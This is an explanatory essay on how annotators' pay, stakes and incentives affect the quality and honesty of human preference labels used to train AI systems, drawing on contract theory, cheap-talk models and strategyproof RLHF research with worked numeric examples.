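# Feedback for AI training: people with a stake in the learner compared with paid annotators

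## Who gives feedback to AI systems and what they gain by it

Companies train AI systems such as chatbots partly on human judgements of how the systems behave. Some of these judges have a stake in the system, meaning they gain or lose depending on how it turns out. They may own it, use it, or volunteer for a project they care about. Others are annotators paid by the label or by the hour, with no further interest in the result. This difference may affect people's effort, honesty and accuracy, and how soon they tire. No published study seems to have randomly assigned a stake or a wage to people judging answers for one of the most advanced models, so most of the evidence comes from related settings.

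In an invented example, a shopkeeper keeps the month's sales in a spreadsheet, with refunds as negative numbers, and asks a chatbot for a formula that gives the takings after refunds. The chatbot offers two answers. The short one adds up the column. The long one adds up the column and then subtracts every row marked "refund", with a friendly explanation of why refunds have to come off. The long one is wrong, because subtracting a negative number adds it back. With sales of £5,000 and refunds of £300, it gives £5,000 instead of £4,700.

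The shopkeeper has good reason to try both formulas, because the total will go on a tax return, and has the till roll to check them against. A contractor who sees the same pair as the 212th item of the day could also find the mistake with a few minutes in a spreadsheet. But the fee is the same whichever answer the contractor picks, and the long one looks more thorough. Many contractors would still check, out of pride in the work or fear of losing it, and plenty of shopkeepers would pick the friendly answer without checking and find out about the £300 much later.

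### From a click to a trained system

A preference label records which answer a person judged better. In *Lecture 8* of a course on training with human feedback, Lambert gives two reasons to collect these labels. The first is that people can reliably tell which of two answers is better long before they could write the better one. The second is that many requests have no correct answer. Lambert's example is two chatbots' poems about an optimistic goldfish, one in neat rhyming couplets and the other in looser verse.

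The labels then go through three steps.

1. A person reads a prompt and two answers and picks one. Some interfaces also ask how much better it is, or allow a tie, but Lambert reports that almost everyone reduces the result to one chosen and one rejected answer before training.
2. Engineers train a separate model, the reward model, on a large collection of these pairs. It takes a prompt and a single answer and produces a number, the score.
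3. The chatbot writes new answers, the reward model scores them, and a learning algorithm adjusts the chatbot so that high-scoring answers become more likely.

This procedure is called reinforcement learning from human feedback, or RLHF. Some developers skip the reward model and train the chatbot directly on the pairs, but they still need the same labels.

Training the reward model requires a rule that connects scores to choices. The usual one is a formula that the statisticians Bradley and Terry published in 1952. If r(A) and r(B) are the scores of two answers to the same prompt, the probability that a person prefers A is

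$$P(A \text{ preferred to } B) = \frac{e^{r(A)}}{e^{r(A)} + e^{r(B)}}$$

Suppose the rhyming poem scores 2 and the looser one scores 1. Then e² is about 7.39 and e¹ about 2.72, so the formula gives the rhyming poem a 7.39 / (7.39 + 2.72), or 73%, chance of being picked. Only the gap between the scores matters, so scores of 12 and 11 would give the same result, and equal scores give 50%. Training runs the calculation backwards to find the scores that make people's choices as probable as possible. If 73 people in 100 pick the rhyming poem, the scores end up about one point apart. Random clicks move the 73 towards 50 and shrink the gap.

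In the third step, the reward model replaces human judges. It scores answers that nobody has read, using whatever it learned from the labels, including any bad patterns.

### The people who judge

What a careful judgement is worth to the person who makes it varies a good deal.

- An owner has a system that learns for them alone. Metz, Lindner and colleagues (2024), in *Mapping out the Space of Human Feedback for Reinforcement Learning*, use the example of a household robot that must learn where its new owners want things stowed. Owners who give sloppy feedback find the cups in the wrong cupboard, and owners who take trouble collect the whole benefit.
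- A user of a shared product gains at once from picking the better of two answers. The label itself brings the user much less, since it joins a pool from a great many other people and can barely move the next version of the model. The shopkeeper's stake is mostly in the answer on the screen.
- A volunteer gives time to a project, for instance an open model that works in a minority language. The gain is the progress of the project, perhaps with some learning, company or credit on the side.
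- An expert contractor, such as a doctor or a lawyer, earns a fee for judging answers in a professional field. Care pays if it brings the next contract.
- A crowdworker takes small tasks through an online platform, often for low pay. Care brings money only as far as somebody checks the work, and the employer usually cannot see how much thought went into a click. Economists call this problem moral hazard.

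Employees of the AI company fit none of these well. They draw a salary, may own shares, and often use the product all day.

Paid annotators are also the only people on the list who are supposed to judge by written instructions rather than their own preferences. A contractor who dislikes rhyme, for example, should still mark a rhyming poem higher if the instructions favour it. Lambert describes these instructions as pages of guidance that people outside the laboratory normally never see. One of the rare public sets, written for OpenAI's 2022 InstructGPT model, covers how to rank answers for helpfulness, truthfulness and harmlessness. Lambert considers it an open question whether annotators follow such instructions or their own values.

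### Stake, pay, expertise and choice

People with a stake in an AI system often also work unpaid, know the subject and have chosen the task, so it is easy to mistake the effect of one of these other traits for the effect of the stake. The four traits don't always occur together. A nurse who rates a triage assistant that her own ward will use from next month has a stake, but she is paid for her time. Somebody who votes on anonymous chatbot answers on a public website is unpaid and may never notice how the models turn out. A tax lawyer who marks answers at an hourly rate has expertise but no stake. A shopkeeper who checks a spreadsheet formula from an AI system against the till roll has a stake but lacks expertise, and if the till roll were missing, the stake would be little help in spotting a wrong formula.

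Whether people choose to give feedback is also separate from whether they are paid or have a stake in the system. A crowdworker may choose a task because it looks interesting, while an employee who holds shares in the company may have to rate fifty answers because her manager wants them by Friday.

Simple comparisons between volunteers and paid workers are hard to interpret. If volunteers label more accurately, the reason might be that they care about the outcome, but it might equally be that only people who like the subject volunteered, that they knew more to begin with, or that they could stop when they got bored. To measure the effect of a stake, a researcher has to vary the stake and keep these other factors constant. Lambert lists paid versus volunteer labelling among the unsettled questions about preference data, along with whether labels produced at work carry over to end users.

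### What counts as good feedback

In this comparison, feedback quality means how accurately a label records the judgement the person giving it would reach with careful thought and, where the question has a factual answer, whether that judgement is correct. Some definitions are broader. For example, Metz and colleagues surveyed 141 papers and settled on seven quality criteria, some of which concern the interface or the learning system and have little to do with the person's diligence.

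*How Humans Help LLMs* (Liu, Wang and colleagues, 2025) presents a simple model of diligence. An annotator judges a share η (eta) of the items with care, called the effort level, and in effect flips a coin for the rest. If η is 0.8, one label in five is a coin flip, though half of those flips will match the answer the annotator would have chosen anyway. Nobody can observe η directly, so employers and researchers estimate it, or feedback quality more generally, from things they can count.

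Employers can check annotators' accuracy by mixing in a few items with known answers, called golden questions, such as a pair of responses to a spreadsheet question. These catch people who are not reading, but they only cover tasks that have a right answer. An annotator who gets every spreadsheet question right may still click at random when comparing two poems about a goldfish, where there is no right answer to check against. An employer who declares one poem correct and uses the pair as a golden question anyway will penalise careful annotators who prefer the other poem.

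Agreement between people is an especially weak test of how carefully they judge matters of taste. Suppose 73% of the public prefers the rhyming poem in a pair. Two members of that public who both judge carefully will agree only 61% of the time (0.73 × 0.73 + 0.27 × 0.27), while someone who flips a coin will agree with anybody 50% of the time. The difference is only eleven percentage points, so an inspector needs many items to detect it reliably.

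Liu and colleagues used four real preference datasets to calculate how many items an inspector must check per annotator. An inspector can pass a careless annotator or fail a careful one. In three of the datasets, where most pairs are close calls, the inspector had to check 100 to 500 items per annotator to bring the combined risk of these mistakes down to a reasonable level. In the fourth, where most pairs have a clear winner, far fewer were needed. These figures are optimistic because the calculation assumes the inspector knows the true share of people who prefer each answer. A weekly check on an annotator who labels 1,000 items a week would mean reviewing a few hundred of them, and a company with the budget for that could hire the experts to do the labelling instead.

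By the same arithmetic, a careful annotator can score worse than one who flips a coin. If the expert checking the work belongs to a group in which 73% prefer the looser poem, a fully careful annotator from the rhyme-loving public will agree with the expert only 39% of the time, compared with 50% for the coin-flipper.

**Agreement with oneself.** Liu and colleagues prefer to show the annotator some items twice and see whether the label repeats, a self-consistency check. In their model the two labels match with probability

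$$\frac{1}{2} + \frac{\eta(1-\delta)}{2}$$

where δ (delta) allows for careful people who waver. With δ at 0.1, full care gives 95% agreement and pure coin-flipping gives 50%. That is a much wider gap than 61 against 50, and nobody's taste has to match anybody else's.

A self-consistency check assumes that careless people answer at random. It is good at finding people who do, but poor at finding those who follow a lazy rule, which seems at least as natural for a fast worker paid by the label. Someone who always clicks on the longer answer without reading it will repeat their choices perfectly. So will a conscientious annotator who falls for the same wrong spreadsheet formula both times. Honest people can also fail the check because, as Lambert points out, preferences drift during and after labelling.

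Companies ultimately want a better system, but Liu and colleagues think it is nearly impossible to judge individual annotators by the performance of the system they help train. Companies pool each person's labels with those of other annotators, and often with labels from AI systems, and the results arrive late, as dozens of different test scores. This measure works better for comparing whole groups, if somebody trains one system on each group's labels and changes nothing else. Even then, someone must decide what counts as better. If a panel decides by preference, the disagreement about goldfish poems comes back, and a system that pleases the majority can score well even though the careful labels of a minority had no influence on it.

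Liu and colleagues cite noise rates above 20% in many preference datasets. Some of that noise is carelessness and some is probably honest disagreement, but the rate alone doesn't show how much of each there is.

### Human labels in frontier training in 2026

Developers now use other training signals alongside preference labels. When a program can check the result, as with a mathematical answer or code that must pass tests, they reward the system for passing and need no human opinion. Code can also produce preference pairs. In Lambert's example, a model describes the ocean once with an instruction to use only lowercase letters and once without, and the answer that follows the instruction is automatically marked as preferred.

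For work that no program can check, developers also use rubrics, which are lists of criteria for a good answer. Experts or AI models write the criteria, and a model typically marks the answers. *JudgmentBench* (2026) counts rubrics and preference labels as the two dominant forms of supervision for such work. Among developers that have published their methods, the Chinese laboratory DeepSeek has gone furthest. *DeepSeek-V4* (2026) describes dropping the conventional reward model. Rubrics guide the training data, and the model being trained also judges the answers. DeepSeek still needed human annotations, but only "a minimal set". If a small set of labels steers a judge that then marks everything else, each label presumably matters more than when there were many.

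Human preferences can also shape the rubrics, one stage earlier. *Learning Query-Specific Rubrics from Human Preferences for DeepResearch Report Generation* (2026) used preference labels to train a model that writes a separate rubric for each research question. These rubrics predicted readers' preferences substantially better than general criteria written by people, which did hardly better than chance.

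The large American laboratories publish less about method, but the EU's AI Act now requires them to publish summaries of their training content. Enforcement began on 2 August 2026, according to AIAL's *GPAI Training Transparency*, an assessment of 80 such summaries. Google's *Public Summary of Training Content for General-Purpose AI models* (2026) lists human-preference data in the later training of the Gemini 3 Pro family, as does Google DeepMind's *Gemini 3 Pro Model Card*. The summary does not cover the newer Gemini 4. OpenAI's *Public Summary of Training Content for GPT-6 Astra* (2026) lists data from vendors and experienced professionals, interactions with users of its products, and synthetic data. It does not mention preference labels, but the EU's form has no heading for them, so the omission is weak evidence that OpenAI used none.

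Crowdworkers, users and employees may all contribute to the training of Anthropic's models. In its *System Card* (2026) for Claude Fable 5.1, Anthropic states that it engages workers through data platforms for "preference selection", safety evaluation and adversarial testing. In its *Public Summary of Training Content* (2026) for Claude Opus 5, it lists preference data used during reinforcement learning and says it may also train on chats that users have rated with the thumbs buttons, and on data from its employees' use of internal models. It does not say how much each group contributes.

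## Economic models of effort under pay and under a shared outcome

A crowdworker, a user and an employee who judge the same pair of answers all give up time and concentration to do it well, but they get different things back. An economist would write each person's position as a payoff:

$$U(\eta) = W(\eta) + s\,V(\eta) - C(\eta)$$

Here η is again the effort level. W is pay, V is the value of the trained system to everyone it benefits, and C is the cost of effort, all measured in money. The share of V that reaches the person giving feedback is s, which is 0 for an annotator with no interest in the result and 1 for someone who trains a system only for themselves.

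A person who maximises this payoff keeps adding care while the next bit brings in more than it costs, and stops where

$$W'(\eta) + s\,V'(\eta) = C'(\eta)$$

The prime marks stand for the change that a small increase in η makes. The left side includes only pay that varies with care. A generous wage that does not depend on care may attract better people, but in this model it does not increase their effort.

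Liu and colleagues model paid annotators in the same way, but without a stake in the learner. They assume that extra care gets harder as an annotator becomes more careful, so raising the share of careful labels from 95% to 96% is harder than raising it from 50% to 51%. The equation covers only care and leaves out stakeholders who misreport their preferences to steer the system.

### From effort to labels

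If a share p of careful people would pick answer A, an annotator who judges a share η of pairs with care and flips a coin for the rest picks it with probability

$$\eta p + \frac{1-\eta}{2}$$

For the rhyming goldfish poem, p was 73%. An annotator with η at 0.8 picks it 68% of the time, and one with η at 0.5 picks it 62%. A reward model would put the two poems 0.77 points apart if trained on the first annotator's labels and 0.47 points apart if trained on the second's, instead of one point.

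The coin flip is a crude model of carelessness because it makes inattentive people as likely to get an easy pair wrong as a hard one. *Incentivizing High-Quality Human Annotations with Golden Questions* (Liu, Cai and colleagues, 2025) offers an alternative in which low effort shrinks the perceived gap between the two answers. At half effort, a one-point gap feels like half a point, and the annotator again picks the rhyming poem 62% of the time. The two versions give different results when one answer is much better. With a four-point gap, careful people pick the better answer 98% of the time. A half-effort annotator does so 74% of the time in the coin-flip version and 88% in the shrinking version. The shrinking version seems closer to how people skim, since they miss fine distinctions but usually notice nonsense.

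### Pay by the label, by the hour and by results

If someone's time is worth 12 dollars an hour, giving a pair of responses the 30 seconds of extra care it needs costs them 10 cents.

Suppose an annotator earns a flat 5 cents per label, and a careless label takes 15 seconds. An annotator who clicks without reading produces 240 labels an hour and earns 12 dollars. One who spends an extra 30 seconds on each label produces 80 and earns 4 dollars. Pay is the same for good and bad labels, so W′ is zero, and the annotator's best effort level is also zero. A higher rate doesn't help if there are always more labels to do. At 10 cents a label, the extra 30 seconds means 20 cents in lost earnings instead of 10.

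An annotator paid by the hour is paid for the extra time a careful judgement takes, so care demands only concentration. Care still isn't rewarded, but there may be little reason to avoid it. Holmström and Milgrom (1991), in *Multitask Principal-Agent Analyses*, assume that people enjoy work, or at least don't mind it, up to some limit. The annotator therefore loses nothing by following the instructions until they reach that limit, after which each further careful judgement is unwelcome effort that earns nothing extra. So hourly pay should get some care, though perhaps less than the employer wants. A quota of labels per hour would restore the incentive to rush that flat pay per label creates.

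If the employer could see η, the contract could demand a certain level of care. In *Moral hazard and observability*, Holmström (1979) looks for the best contract when effort is hidden. In one example, a repairman's effort affects how long a machine runs before it breaks down. The owner sees when the machine breaks but can't tell bad work from bad luck. With the numbers Holmström chose, the best possible contract gets half the effort the owner would get by watching. He also proved that any further information about effort, however imperfect, allows a better contract, which is the economic case for quality checks and bonuses that depend on them.

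The employer can instead pay for measured results. In his Nobel lecture, Holmström (2016), in *Pay For Performance and Beyond*, works through the simplest version. The worker gets a fixed sum plus a fraction α (alpha) of each dollar of measured value, and so works until the next bit of effort costs α. If α were 1, the worker would put in the ideal amount of effort. But the measure is noisy, so a larger α also means a bigger gamble with the worker's income, and a worker who dislikes risk will want compensation for it. The employer does best with

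$$\alpha^* = \frac{1}{1 + r\sigma^2 c''}$$

where r is the worker's dislike of risk, σ² (sigma squared) is the noise in the measure, and c″ is how steeply the cost of extra effort rises. If the product of the three is 1, the worker should get half of each measured dollar. If the noise is ten times as large, the share falls to a eleventh, or 9%. Preference labels are hard to grade, so they belong at the noisy end, where pay for results has to be weak.

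A sole owner needs no contract. With s = 1 and no wage, the condition becomes V′ = C′, so the owner weighs the whole benefit of care against its whole cost. If the 30 seconds of care costs 10 cents and adds 50 cents to the value of the owner's system, the owner takes the care and gains 40 cents. In Holmström's model, a worker who doesn't mind risk makes the same effort when renting the business for a fixed fee and keeping everything it earns.

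### Counted and uncounted work

So far the annotator has decided only how careful to be. Holmström and Milgrom study jobs with several parts that compete for the same attention, some easy to measure and some not. A client can check whether a builder renovating a house finishes on time, but often can't check whether the work is thorough. If thoroughness is essential and every hour spent on it is an hour taken from speed, any bonus for speed draws all the builder's attention to speed. Holmström and Milgrom prove that the best contract is then a fixed wage with no bonus. This holds even for a builder who doesn't mind risk, so the noise in the previous formula isn't the reason.

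An annotator's labels are easy to count, but the thought behind them is hard to measure. Flat pay per label strongly rewards the number of labels and gives nothing for the thought, which is the kind of contract they warn against. Their example is a factory that pays by the piece and gets more output of lower quality. They add that the few manufacturers who use piece rates often also monitor quality closely, as their theory would suggest.

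Adding a measure of quality helps only as far as the measure covers what the employer wants. In his lecture, Holmström gives the example of Atlanta's public schools, where test scores became a basis for judging schools and teachers. Investigators found cheating on the 2009 tests in 44 of 56 schools, and 178 teachers and principals had corrected pupils' answers. If an annotation company pays for agreement with an expert reviewer, annotators may similarly start to guess what the reviewer likes.

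There is some evidence that firms in other industries behave as the theory suggests. Holmström and Milgrom cite research on electronics companies, which tended to employ their own salespeople when individual sales were hard to measure and to use independent agents when they weren't. They also note that fast-food franchisees, who own their restaurants, kept at least 90% of sales revenue after royalties, while managers of nearly identical company-owned restaurants typically got no bonus on sales or profit. They argue that companies withhold the bonus because a manager who doesn't own the restaurant would pursue short-term sales and let the restaurant run down. An owner can be trusted with strong incentives because the owner also bears the long-term damage. These patterns fit the theory but don't test it, because companies may choose between owners and employees for other reasons.

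Holmström and Milgrom also suggest splitting jobs by how easy they are to measure. An AI company could pay by results for pairs with a checkable answer, such as the spreadsheet formulas, and give the poems to different people on a fixed wage. If one person did both for a single mixed payment, they would give most of their attention to the formulas.

### Checking an AI system's suggestions

Paying for accuracy is also difficult when an AI system suggests a label and the annotator only has to accept or correct it. Suppose one suggestion in 100 is wrong, and checking each item takes 10 cents' worth of effort and catches every mistake. Checking changes only one label in 100, so the reward for a correct label has to exceed 10 dollars to make checking worthwhile. An annotator who accepts every suggestion still collects that reward on the other 99 items. If only one suggestion in 1,000 is wrong,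 the reward has to exceed 100 dollars.

Hamsa Bastani and Gérard Cachon of the Wharton School call this the human-AI contracting paradox. The Wharton AI & Analytics Initiative describes their work in *When Better AI Makes Oversight Harder*. Yin, Su and Li prove a more general result in *Overcoming the Incentive Collapse Paradox* (2026). For a simple reward per correct item, the expected payment must grow at least in proportion to one over the error rate. More complex rules, including random spot checks and rewards for agreeing with other annotators, might slow this growth, but no rule based only on accuracy caps the payment. They assume that pay can't fall below zero, so the employer can't recover the money by charging people for mistakes.

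Their solution is to plant wrong suggestions in items where the employer knows the answer, and to pay annotators a bonus for catching them. If one item in 20 is planted and checking an item takes effort the annotator values at 10 cents, a bonus of a little over 2 dollars makes checking worthwhile, however good the AI system becomes. This only works if annotators can't tell in advance which items are planted.

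An owner doesn't face the paradox. If a check costs 10 cents and a missed mistake costs the owner 50 dollars, then at one mistake in 100 a check is worth 50 cents, and the owner makes it. At one in 1,000 it is worth only 5 cents, so the owner is right to stop checking. An employer with the same 50 dollars at risk would also want the check at one mistake in 100, but would have to offer about 10 dollars a label to get it through accuracy pay alone.

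### Paying by the model's later performance

A company might try to give annotators an artificial stake by paying them according to how well the trained model performs. Liu and colleagues object that the model's scores arrive late and reflect all the annotators' labels together.

Suppose 1,000 annotators each label 1,000 pairs a week, and the model's test score rises by one point for every 0.1 increase in their average effort. If one annotator goes from 0.8 to full effort, they label 200 more pairs carefully, at a cost to them of 20 dollars. This raises average effort by 0.0002 and the score by 0.002 points. The company would have to pay this annotator 10,000 dollars per point to cover that cost.

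Test scores also move for reasons unrelated to the labels, such as a change in the training method or ordinary variation between training runs. If these shift the score by half a point, the annotator's pay moves by 5,000 dollars, more than ten times the earnings from a 40-hour week at 12 dollars an hour. The company would be paying for chance, and it would owe the same amount to each of the other 999 annotators. Because the noise is so large compared with one person's contribution, the best reward under Holmström's formula is close to zero.

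Employers usually filter out luck that affects all workers by comparing them with one another, but annotators who train the same model share a single score. Training a separate model on each annotator's labels would allow a comparison, but it would be far too expensive. The wait for results is a smaller problem in principle, since companies already pay executives partly in shares that they can't sell for years. But crowdworkers may leave long before the model is ready, and those who need money for rent now will put little value on a bonus that might arrive months later.

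### A stake divided among many

The same problem arises when people share a stake in the outcome, even without an employer. Suppose the careful label is still worth 50 cents, but that benefit is split equally among 1,000 people. The person who takes the care pays 10 cents and gets back 0.05 cents, so it isn't worth it for them. If all 1,000 people took care over one label each, each would pay 10 cents and receive 50. But each would do better still by leaving the work to the other 999, which economists call free-riding.

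With these numbers, taking care is worth the cost to an individual only in groups of fewer than five. Even if a million people each gained 0.05 cents, making the label worth 500 dollars in total, none of them would have a selfish reason to spend 10 cents on it. Unequal shares can change this. A hospital that receives 30% of the benefit of a shared triage assistant gains 15 cents from the label, so it will take the care alone, and the smaller clinics will benefit for free.

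In *Moral Hazard in Teams*, Holmström (1982) argues that when a group divides its output among its members, an outsider can help by running a payment scheme whose payouts don't have to add up to that output. For instance, the outsider could pay everyone a bonus only if the group reaches a target, so that each member could lose the whole bonus by slacking. That might work for five colleagues with a clear target, but among the 1,000 annotators, one person's 0.002 points would almost never decide whether the model reached its target.

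A similar problem arises in federated learning, in which several organisations train a common model while each keeps its own data. *Mechanisms that Incentivize Data Sharing in Federated Learning* (2022) shows that if every participant gets the full benefit of the model regardless of what it contributed, almost none contribute any data. The paper proposes making each participant's benefit depend on its contribution. It also shows an advantage of sharing, which is that participants who split the work can get a model for a task too hard for any of them alone.

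A chatbot developer could make the benefit conditional by training a personal version on each user's feedback, so that careful users get better answers. Users would then have incentives closer to those of the household robot's owner, but the developer would lose much of the advantage of pooling labels.

### Free-riding in practice

People free-ride less than this model implies. In *The Market for Evaluations*, Avery, Resnick and Zeckhauser argue on theoretical grounds that people will supply too few product reviews, because a review takes time to write and mostly helps others. *Auction Markets for Evaluations* tested a simplified version of this theory in the laboratory. When participants could not sell their evaluations in a market, they did provide too few, but the shortfall was much smaller than the theory implied.

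Zhang and Zhu (2011), in *Group Size and Incentives to Contribute*, found that when a block cut off part of Chinese Wikipedia's contributors, those who could still edit reduced their contributions by 42.8% on average. If they had been free-riding, they should have contributed more, because they had fewer others to rely on. Zhang and Zhu attribute the drop to the loss of much of the audience and company that contributors enjoy. The payoff equation could include this benefit as an extra term, which would grow with group size while the material stake per person shrinks.

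Harper, Li and colleagues, in *An Economic Model of User Rating in an Online Recommender System*, fitted a payoff equation to users of the film website MovieLens, who have a personal stake in rating films because the site uses their ratings to recommend others to them. The equation adds the value of better recommendations to the fun of rating and of browsing the site, then subtracts a term for the time that rating takes. In 2004, the researchers surveyed 357 users and compared their answers with their behaviour on the site.

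Users who found rating more fun had rated more films, and those with higher time costs had rated fewer. Users with a higher estimated benefit from better recommendations had also rated more, but this effect wasn't statistically significant, although 92% of users had named recommendations among their top three reasons for using the site. The study is weak evidence that the stake hardly mattered, because many users refused to put a money value on a free service. The researchers therefore had to estimate the benefit indirectly, and their estimates matched users' own figures poorly. People with unusual taste also rated more films, as the stake theory implies, since other people's ratings are less useful for predicting what they will like. But this may be because film buffs have unusual taste and enjoy rating.

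In a later experiment on the same site, Chen, Harper and colleagues (2010), in *Social Comparisons and Contributions to Online Communities*, left the recommendations unchanged but told users how many films the median user had rated. Those below the median increased their monthly ratings by 530%, and those above it cut theirs by 62%. Both MovieLens studies measured how many ratings people gave, not how carefully they gave them, and people trying to catch up with the median may well rate films faster.

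### Interest, reputation and fear of rejection

Interest in the task lowers C, or turns it into a benefit for the first hour or so. An annotator who likes poetry may read both goldfish poems twice without being paid to. But that interest gives the annotator no particular reason to check a spreadsheet formula, which the shopkeeper will check however dull it is, because the shopkeeper has a stake in the result.

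Reputation adds a future reward to W. At 10 cents a pair, careful work on 500 pairs costs the annotator 50 dollars. If a follow-on contract is worth 500 dollars more to the annotator than the next best job, the care is worthwhile if it raises the chance of getting that contract by more than ten percentage points. Holmström points out that such career incentives can be strong enough to make bonuses unnecessary, and that they tend to be stronger inside firms, where people know whom they need to impress. They can also be too strong and lead people to pander to the boss. An expert contractor with a named project manager probably has more of this incentive than an anonymous crowdworker, whose careful labels may go unnoticed.

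Fear of having their work rejected can give paid annotators some of the motivation that a shared outcome would. *Incentivizing High-Quality Human Annotations with Golden Questions* opens with a Reddit post by someone who claimed to have made almost 2,000 dollars on the annotation platform Outlier. The post describes people who tried to cheat and then complained about being removed and not paid.

If an employer checks one label in 20 against a known answer, an annotator who flips coins fails half the checks. The expected penalty for a careless label is then one fortieth of the penalty for a failed check. Once a failed check costs the annotator more than 4 dollars, which is the pay for 80 labels at 5 cents each, the expected penalty exceeds 10 cents per careless label and the annotator is better off labeling carefully.

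That calculation works for spreadsheet formulas, where a careful annotator passes every check. On the goldfish poems, a careful annotator drawn from the public fails 27% of checks that treat the rhyming poem as correct, compared with 50% for an annotator who flips a coin. The penalty has to rise to about 8.70 dollars to make care worthwhile, and careful annotators then lose nearly 12 cents a label in penalties. That is more than twice what the label pays, so annotators who do the calculation will look for other work.

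## Models of honest and strategic reporting

The payoff equation treats the trained system as equally valuable to everyone, but people with a stake often want different things from the same system. Suppose a hospital is training a triage assistant and asks a nurse which of two answers fits its policy better. The hospital wants few unnecessary referrals. The nurse is blamed when a sick patient waits too long, so she would like the assistant to be more cautious than the policy. Her stake gives her a good reason to read both answers carefully, but also a reason to pick the more cautious one even when she knows the other fits the policy better.

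Feedback is strategic if people depart from their real judgement to change the result or their pay. A stake in the learner makes people try harder whatever their aims, but it gives them a reason to be honest only if they want what the developer wants. Their aims can differ even when users aren't trying to manipulate the result, since users may reward what pleases them at the moment while the developer cares about what helps them later.

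### Cheap talk

*Strategic Information Transmission* (Crawford and Sobel, 1982) models an expert who knows something that a decision maker needs to know, but who wants a somewhat different decision than the decision maker does. Economists call the expert's messages cheap talk, because sending them doesn't in itself make the expert better or worse off and the decision maker can't check them.

Suppose only the nurse knows the right level of caution for the triage assistant, which is equally likely to be anywhere from 0 to 100. She wants the assistant set 10 points above the right level. If the hospital believed her, she would add 10 to every report. The hospital would expect this and subtract 10, so she would add 20, and so on. Crawford and Sobel proved that the two can reach an equilibrium only if the nurse names a range instead of an exact level.

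In *Lecture 4* of an MIT course, Wolitzky (2024) gives a formula in which each range must be wider than the one below it by four times the bias. With a bias of 10 points, only two ranges are possible, 0 to 30 and 30 to 100, and the hospital picks the middle of whichever the nurse names, 15 or 65. If the right level is exactly 30, the nurse wants 40, which is 25 points from both, so she gains nothing by naming the wrong range. With a bias of 2 points, she could credibly distinguish five ranges. With a bias of 25 or more, the hospital learns nothing from her.

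The nurse loses from this too. With the two ranges, the setting misses her target by about 20 points (root mean square). If she could commit to telling the truth and the hospital believed her, it would miss by 10.

In this model, doubling how strongly the nurse feels would change nothing, because lying has no downside for her and only the distance between her aim and the hospital's matters. But most people dislike lying. *Strategic Information Transmission* (Blume, Lai and Lim, 2017), a survey of experiments that shares Crawford and Sobel's title, describes a model in which bigger lies are worse for the liar. People then exaggerate until a bigger lie would harm them more than it helps. This suggests that someone with a lot at stake will exaggerate more than someone who cares little about the result.

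The experiments in the survey support the theory's main prediction, since senders usually conveyed more information when their interests were closer to the receiver's. But people were also more honest than the theory predicts. Cai and Wang found that many senders told the truth even when interests were so far apart that, in theory, no information should have got through. Another team filmed senders' eyes and found that their pupils dilated more when they told bigger lies, which might reflect guilt or just mental effort. But when Minozzi and Woon had two senders advise one receiver over 24 or 32 rounds, the senders exaggerated more as the game went on.

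### A shared payoff

Full honesty can be stable if the expert and the decision maker want exactly the same thing. *Cooperative Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Hadfield-Menell, Dragan and colleagues, 2016) starts from this case. In its model, a person and a robot receive the same payoff, which depends on the person's preferences, and only the person knows those preferences. The person therefore gains by teaching the robot and doesn't need to be paid to do it.

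In one example, a person wants paperclips and staples. She makes two items while a robot watches, and then the robot makes either 90 of one kind or 50 of each. A paperclip is worth 0.49 to her and a staple 0.51. If she were working alone, she would make two staples, worth 1.02, instead of one of each, worth 1.00. But the robot would take two staples as a sign of a strong preference and make 90 more, worth 45.9. If she makes one of each, the robot makes 50 of each, worth 50, so she gives up 0.02 on her own items to gain 4.1 on the robot's.

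The robot learns more from her choice than it would have from one that literally recorded what she preferred at that moment. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues expect experienced users to teach this way. They tested the idea with 500 simulated people steering a robot around a grid. The robot learned their preferences better from demonstrations chosen to teach than from demonstrations chosen only to collect the most reward.

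The owner of a household robot comes close to fitting this model, having a full stake in what the robot learns and no reason to mislead it. But the model also assumes that people know what they want and can predict how the robot will interpret them. A well-meaning owner who predicts this wrongly could still teach the robot the wrong thing.

Even people who want the same result need time to understand each other. In one experiment that Blume and colleagues describe, senders and receivers had identical payoffs but could communicate only with symbols that had no agreed meaning. In the first round, they understood each other 48% of the time, no better than chance. By the twentieth round, with a record of how the group had used the symbols, the rate was 95%.

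### Exaggeration in a group

A developer who trains one system for many people has to combine their preferences. Suppose five people share an assistant, and the developer asks each how cautious it should be on a 100-point scale. They want 20, 30, 50, 60 and 60. If everyone reports honestly and the developer takes the average, the setting is 44. If one of the two people who want 60 reports 100 instead, the average rises to 52, which is closer to what that person wants.

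The others can do the same. Once all five report whatever serves them best, the people who want 20 and 30 both say 0, the two who want 60 say 100, and the one who wants 50 says 50. The average is then 50, and the developer can no longer tell the person who wants 20 from the one who wants 30.

Taking the median removes this incentive. The middle of the five honest answers is 50, and it stays at 50 when the fifth person reports 100. That person could move it only by reporting less than 50, which would push the setting further from 60.

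Kawamura (2008), in *Communication for Public Goods*, shows that exaggeration gets worse as a group grows, even when the decision maker only wants what is best for everyone. Suppose reports are averaged, and someone wants a result of 60 but expects the others to average 50. In a group of five, an honest report gives 52, and this person would have to report 100 to get 60. In a group of 1,000, an honest report gives 50.01 and a report of 100 gives 50.05, so almost anyone who wants more than 50 has a reason to report the maximum. Kawamura proposes asking yes-or-no questions, which let people say which side they are on but not overstate how strongly they feel.

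Annotators can exaggerate a preference even though each label records only which of two outputs they prefer, because their pattern of answers across many pairs also shows how strong the preference is. Under the Bradley-Terry formula, someone with a one-point preference for rhyme picks the rhyming poem in about 73 of 100 similar pairs. By picking it in 98, they can make the preference look about four times as strong.

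Annotators can also gain by lying about a third option. According to *Open Problems in Differentiable Social Choice* (2026), training on pooled labels from people with different tastes can work like a Borda count, a voting rule that gives an option one point each time a voter ranks it above another option. Suppose three annotators prefer short answers to long ones and long ones to chatty ones, while two put long first, short second and chatty last. Short wins by 8 points to 7. If the two dishonestly label chatty answers as better than short ones, short drops to 6 points and long wins with 7.

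### Strategyproof training

In *Strategyproof Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, Kleine Buening, Gan and colleagues (2025) ask whether a training method can make it pointless for annotators to lie about their preferences. They call a method strategyproof if no annotator can expect to get a system they like better by labelling according to false preferences, whatever the other annotators do. They show that two existing methods for combining different people's preferences are not strategyproof.

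One of those methods picks the system with the highest total value to all annotators. In a version of their example, one annotator cares only about detail and another only about warmth. Style A scores 2 for detail and 2 for warmth, and style B scores 3 for detail and 0 for warmth. With honest labels, A totals 4 and B totals 3, so the method picks A. If the first annotator pretends to dislike warmth as much as they like detail, by choosing the colder answer whenever two are equally detailed, A appears to be worth nothing to them. Its total falls to 2, and the method picks B. The first annotator's real benefit rises from 2 to 3, while the second's falls from 2 to 0.

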